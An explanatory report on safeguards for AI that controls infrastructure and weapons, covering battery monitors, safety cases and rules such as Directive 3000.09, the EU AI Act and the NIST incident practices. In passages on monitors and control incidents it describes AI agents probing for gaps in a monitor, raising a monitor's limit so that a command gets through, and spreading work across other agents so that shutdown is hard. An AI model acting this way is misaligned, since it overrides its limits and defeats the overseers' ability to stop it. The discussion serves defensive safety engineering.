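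Dividing the batteries into groups limits the damage if the monitor misses something. With four groups, each under its own controller and able to charge at 7.5 megawatts, one bad command would raise the flow only to 97.5 megawatts, which the line can carry. The groups need separate meters as well as separate software, because the same mistake in all four would still add 30 megawatts.

The operator can also release the system in stages. At first the model runs in shadow mode, where engineers record its commands without carrying them out and count how many the monitor would have refused. Then it controls one group of batteries, and later all four. If the model gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours on average, a month in shadow mode has about an even chance of revealing at least one, and four months has about a 94% chance. Shadow mode can't show how customers or other controllers would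 react to the commands, so some unexpected effects can appear only in the next stage.

A manual override is too slow to stop a bad command, but it can help with problems that develop over hours. For example, the model might sell stored power all afternoon and reach the evening peak with the batteries barely a fifth full. Every command would be within the envelope, but the town would have little reserve. An operator who looked at the forecast could take control of the batteries at three o'clock, and engineers could later add a rule about how much charge the batteries must hold by five. An envelope protects only against harms that people thought of, and an AI agent that plans over many steps has more ways to cause harms they didn't foresee.

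An AI system can also be dangerous when it does nothing. In their study of physical AI in infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a system in unfamiliar conditions may fail to act or may repeat an earlier response. A monitor that checks only commands would miss a failure to act, so the simple controller should also take over whenever the line passes 94 megawatts, whatever the cause. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two technical documents that the international standards body ISO published in 2024. One covers the use of safety functions without AI around equipment that AI controls, and the other covers how people observe an AI system and transfer control away from it. They conclude that AI in infrastructure should have more autonomy only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and regain control in time.

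### What a monitor is worth

If the model gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 unsafe command in 10,000, the rate at which unsafe commands reach the batteries is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000,

or once in 10 million hours, which is about 1,140 years.

Splitting the system like this makes the evidence much easier to collect. A test of the whole system would need to run for about 30 million hours without a failure to support that figure. But an engineer can send the monitor 30,000 made-up unsafe commands, one a second, in less than nine hours. If the monitor refuses them all, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 commands of that kind.

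The multiplication is valid only if the model and the monitor fail independently. Suppose 1% of the model's unsafe commands come from a fault that also misleads the monitor, such as a wrong limit for the line in a database that both of them use. Unsafe commands then get through about once in 99,000 hours, a hundred times as often. A monitor that was otherwise perfect would barely improve this. The difference becomes obvious when many towns use the same design:

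| | One town | 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Once in 1,140 years | Once in 14 months |
| 1% of unsafe commands share a cause with a monitor failure | Once in 11 years | Once in 4 days |

The test with 30,000 commands could not have revealed the shared database, because it covered only the monitor. Engineers have to trace every input that the AI model and the monitor use, then deliberately corrupt some of these inputs to see whether both fail. They can also give the monitor its own meters and power supply, and base it on a simple physical rule instead of a second AI model that might have the same flaws.

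AI agents can also break this independence by finding a gap in the monitor. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Organisations should also keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, according to a summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A monitor that misses 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen commands offers much less protection against an agent that tries commands until one gets through.

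### Whether people can intervene in time

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Some warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is a good argument against relying on an operator to catch each bad command. In the town, the operator would have three seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it.

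In the design above, the monitor and the simple controller do the fast work, while people set the envelope beforehand and decide afterwards whether the AI should regain control. People therefore control the rules rather than each action. This works only if the simple controller has something safe to do. The batteries can safely discharge for an hour while somebody investigates. A missile-defence unit has no equivalent, because ceasing fire may leave its crew exposed to a real missile and continuing may kill a friendly pilot. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires developers to minimise failures but states that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

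Stopping an agent can also be difficult when it works through many other systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants said that isolating one computer may not be enough. The operator may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, and stop any other agents it has given work to. If an override disconnects only one machine, control room staff could therefore wrongly believe they have stopped the agent. A useful drill would give an agent a harmless task across several systems and time how long staff take to stop all of it.

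### Whether safeguards add too much complexity

Each safeguard is another component that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. In the town, the most likely problem is a monitor that rejects safe commands. If the model gives a command every ten seconds and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 100,000, the monitor will take over unnecessarily about every 12 days, or 31 times a year, compared with about 9 unsafe commands a year.

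Whether these false takeovers are acceptable depends on what happens during a takeover. If the batteries only discharge for a while, 31 false takeovers cost the town a little money. If the simple controller cut off the town's power, the town would have about 40 blackouts to avoid 9 possible overloads. Staff may also be tempted to switch off the monitor if false takeovers are frequent.

The objection is more serious when many safeguards respond to the same event. If 100 towns had this design and a dip in voltage triggered every monitor, the batteries would add 1,500 megawatts to the grid at once, about the same size as the drop in demand when Virginia data centres disconnected in July 2024. This could happen even if each town's envelope were flawless, because none of them covers the combined effect. Random delays spread over a minute would reduce the change to about 25 megawatts a second,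 but whoever is responsible for the whole grid would have to require them.

A safeguard is therefore easiest to justify when it is much simpler than the system it guards, when a false alarm does little harm, and when it doesn't act at the same time as thousands of others. The town's monitor easily meets the first two conditions. A second large AI model that reviewed the first one's reasoning might meet none of them, although it could catch mistakes that no simple rule can describe.

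### How a safety case is built

The engineers still have to persuade someone else that these measures are enough. They do so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the town, the main claim might be that the AI will cause an overload at most once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years:

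| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives about one unsafe command in 1,000 hours | Records from shadow mode | They cover only one summer |
| The monitor misses at most 1 unsafe command in 10,000 | The test with 30,000 commands | Real unsafe commands may look different |
| At most 1% of unsafe commands share a cause with a monitor failure | A trace of every input that both use | The engineers may have overlooked one |
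| The simple controller fails in at most 1 takeover in 1,000 | A proof and 3,000 successful trials | The proof assumes today's number of batteries |

Together these figures give one overload in about 90,000 hours, which leaves some room for error. But if each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

Safety engineers sometimes call a recorded doubt a defeater, because it could defeat the claim if justified. A useful entry records who will investigate the doubt, what finding would settle it and how it affects the main claim. If the model gave unsafe commands 50% more often, overloads would occur about once in 60,000 hours and the main claim would still hold. But if 10% of unsafe commands, rather than 1%, shared a cause with a monitor failure, overloads would occur about once in 9,900 hours. The engineers should therefore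 spend more time looking for shared inputs than refining the estimate of the model's error rate.

They should also decide before launch what would reopen the case. The triggers should include a new model version, extra batteries, a new source of data, a new use for the system, and a near miss that contradicts an assumption. An unexpected number of unsafe commands should also reopen it. The engineers predicted about 9 a year, so 20 in one year would be very unlikely to occur by chance and would probably mean that the model or the town had changed.

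Engineers can reuse some of the evidence when they reopen the case. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the tests of the monitor and the proof for the simple controller are still valid, because neither has changed. The engineers need new evidence about the model's error rate and any inputs it now shares with the monitor. This makes frequent updates much more manageable than if all the evidence came from tests of the whole system.

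A safety case can also become a way to avoid hard questions. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had largely treated the case as paperwork. Recording doubts makes such questions more difficult to avoid, but a team can still choose to record only the doubts it knows how to answer. An independent reviewer whose job is to look for ways the system could fail disastrously is probably a better safeguard than a longer document.

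### Which official texts apply

No single law or directive requires all these measures. Directive 3000.09 covers American weapons, and the British armed forces have Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The European Union's AI Act covers some civilian infrastructure, and the United States, Australia and several allies have issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The October practices cover agents that exceed their instructions.

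| Text | Version and force | Interaction between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023, with an update pending; binds the US Department of Defense | Mostly single weapons, though testers must look for emergent behaviour |
| JSP 936 | Part 1 dates from November 2024; binds the UK Ministry of Defence | Mostly single AI projects |
| EU AI Act | 2024, amended in 2026; its duties for infrastructure will bind from December 2027 | Requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems |
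| Allied guidance on operational technology | December 2025; voluntary | Mostly the connection between an AI system and the equipment it serves |
| Practices on control incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary | Covers communication among an organisation's own agents |

### Rules for weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires the weapon to finish an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, which together form something close to an operating envelope. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

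The directive also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but does not prescribe a method. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in each weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The changes that require a new senior review include substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, and to the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. They work much like the triggers in a safety case. An increase in the number of connected weapons isn't on the list, though officials could treat it as a change in surroundings.

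The directive has large gaps. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones or systems that aren't weapons, so it excludes most of the agents that Pentagon staff have built for office work. It also exempts from senior review semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on a base, if they target equipment rather than people. The second exemption seems to include systems like the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Both kinds of weapon must still pass the required tests. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

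The definition of an autonomous weapon matters most when systems interact. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply it mainly to individual drones and munitions, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and coordinates hundreds or thousands of machines. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software that can select and attack targets without a person. It also opposes indefinite caution, because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine, and proposes that US forces experiment in their own exercises. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes, but notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy forbid using them that way. A commander could therefore greatly increase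 a weapon's autonomy without changing its software.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the most recent update as January 2023, and Just Security still described the new version as pending in July. There seems to have been no public announcement since, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

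In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, so that the host country would expel US forces. Testing only for accidental failures would miss that danger.

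Other recent decisions favour speed. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In September he set up a project to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare, with a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

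However, the Pentagon has tightened at least one rule. Since 8 September, it has required a person to review and approve any change AI makes to the safety-critical functions of its software, and development teams to record which models they used (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Those records would help an engineer decide whether to reopen a safety case because of a new model.

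Binding rules are also only useful if people follow them, and some of the Pentagon's AI policies aren't binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which are set out in a memo rather than a formal instruction. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, although monitoring is the only way to find out whether a system has left the conditions in which it was tested. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three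 of its ten approved posts.

British policy accepts that some AI will be unpredictable. According to the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy lists unpredictable behaviour as a risk, particularly in new or complex environments. The policy also states that complete transparency about how each system works is neither desirable nor practicable. JSP 936 turns that policy into instructions for people who develop, buy and use military AI. Unlike the American directive, it isn't limited to weapons, so it also covers logistics models.

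### Rules for civilian infrastructure

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that a safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service. The model that controls the town's batteries would probably qualify, while one that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not.

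The Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to document it, show that it is robust, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. It allows full automation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Where relevant, this includes built-in limits that the AI cannot override, much like the town's envelope and monitor. Overseers must also have the training and authority to do the job.

These duties were due to apply to infrastructure in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). Until then, European operators have to rely mainly on older safety and security rules and on their contracts with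 suppliers.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A targeting system is therefore exempt, but a civilian utility's battery controller would be covered even if the utility served a town with an army base. Infrastructure and defence share many technologies, so a supplier might have to provide far more documentation for a drone that inspects pylons than for a similar military reconnaissance drone.

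*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the allied guidance of December 2025, advises operators to consider whether they need AI at all, keep people responsible for safety and make sure that equipment fails safely. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. This fits the town's setup, where AI is used to find savings and a simple controller protects the line. The guidance is not binding, but a utility could write it into a contract.

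### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

The October practices use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, so they apply to existing agents. They define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits an operator has set on an agent's task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

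The definition doesn't cover every surprise. The order to charge the batteries was a bad decision within the model's assigned job, so it probably wouldn't count. It would be a control incident if an agent raised the monitor's limit from 94 megawatts to 125 to get its command through. NIST, NSA and CISA expressly include unauthorised control of physical equipment. If an outsider tricked the agent into making the same change, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, not as primarily a control incident. A utility that wants to know how often its line was in danger should record all three cases.

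The practices address interaction between agents more directly than the other texts. They advise organisations to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to investigate and pause similar agents after an incident. Before restarting, staff should check that the monitors and shutdown controls work and that the new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that a clean restart is not evidence that the problem is fixed. It proposes a standard record of near misses that organisations in different countries could share, including the agent's task, the limit it crossed and how staff contained it.

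The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though they may also apply to those that use them. This leaves out the people whose systems an agent might enter. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. It recommends that potential victims keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems and store them where no agent can alter them. The co-founder's company may benefit from this advice, but it is sensible for a utility, because an agent that the utility never bought could harm its control room.

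Practical methods for monitoring AI after deployment are still immature. In March, NIST (2026) reviewed three workshops and the research literature and found repeated calls for more guidance on this. According to the *National Law Review*, the October practices are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary.

None of these texts clearly makes anyone responsible for what happens when two companies' controllers react to each other. A hundred towns could each comply with the AI Act and still discharge their batteries at the same moment. Grid regulators may be better placed to deal with this, because they already set conditions for connecting equipment, whether or not it contains AI. The US energy regulator, for example, has ordered binding standards for large data centres. A similar standard for batteries could limit how much power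 may switch at once, and engineers could check compliance without predicting what any AI model will do.
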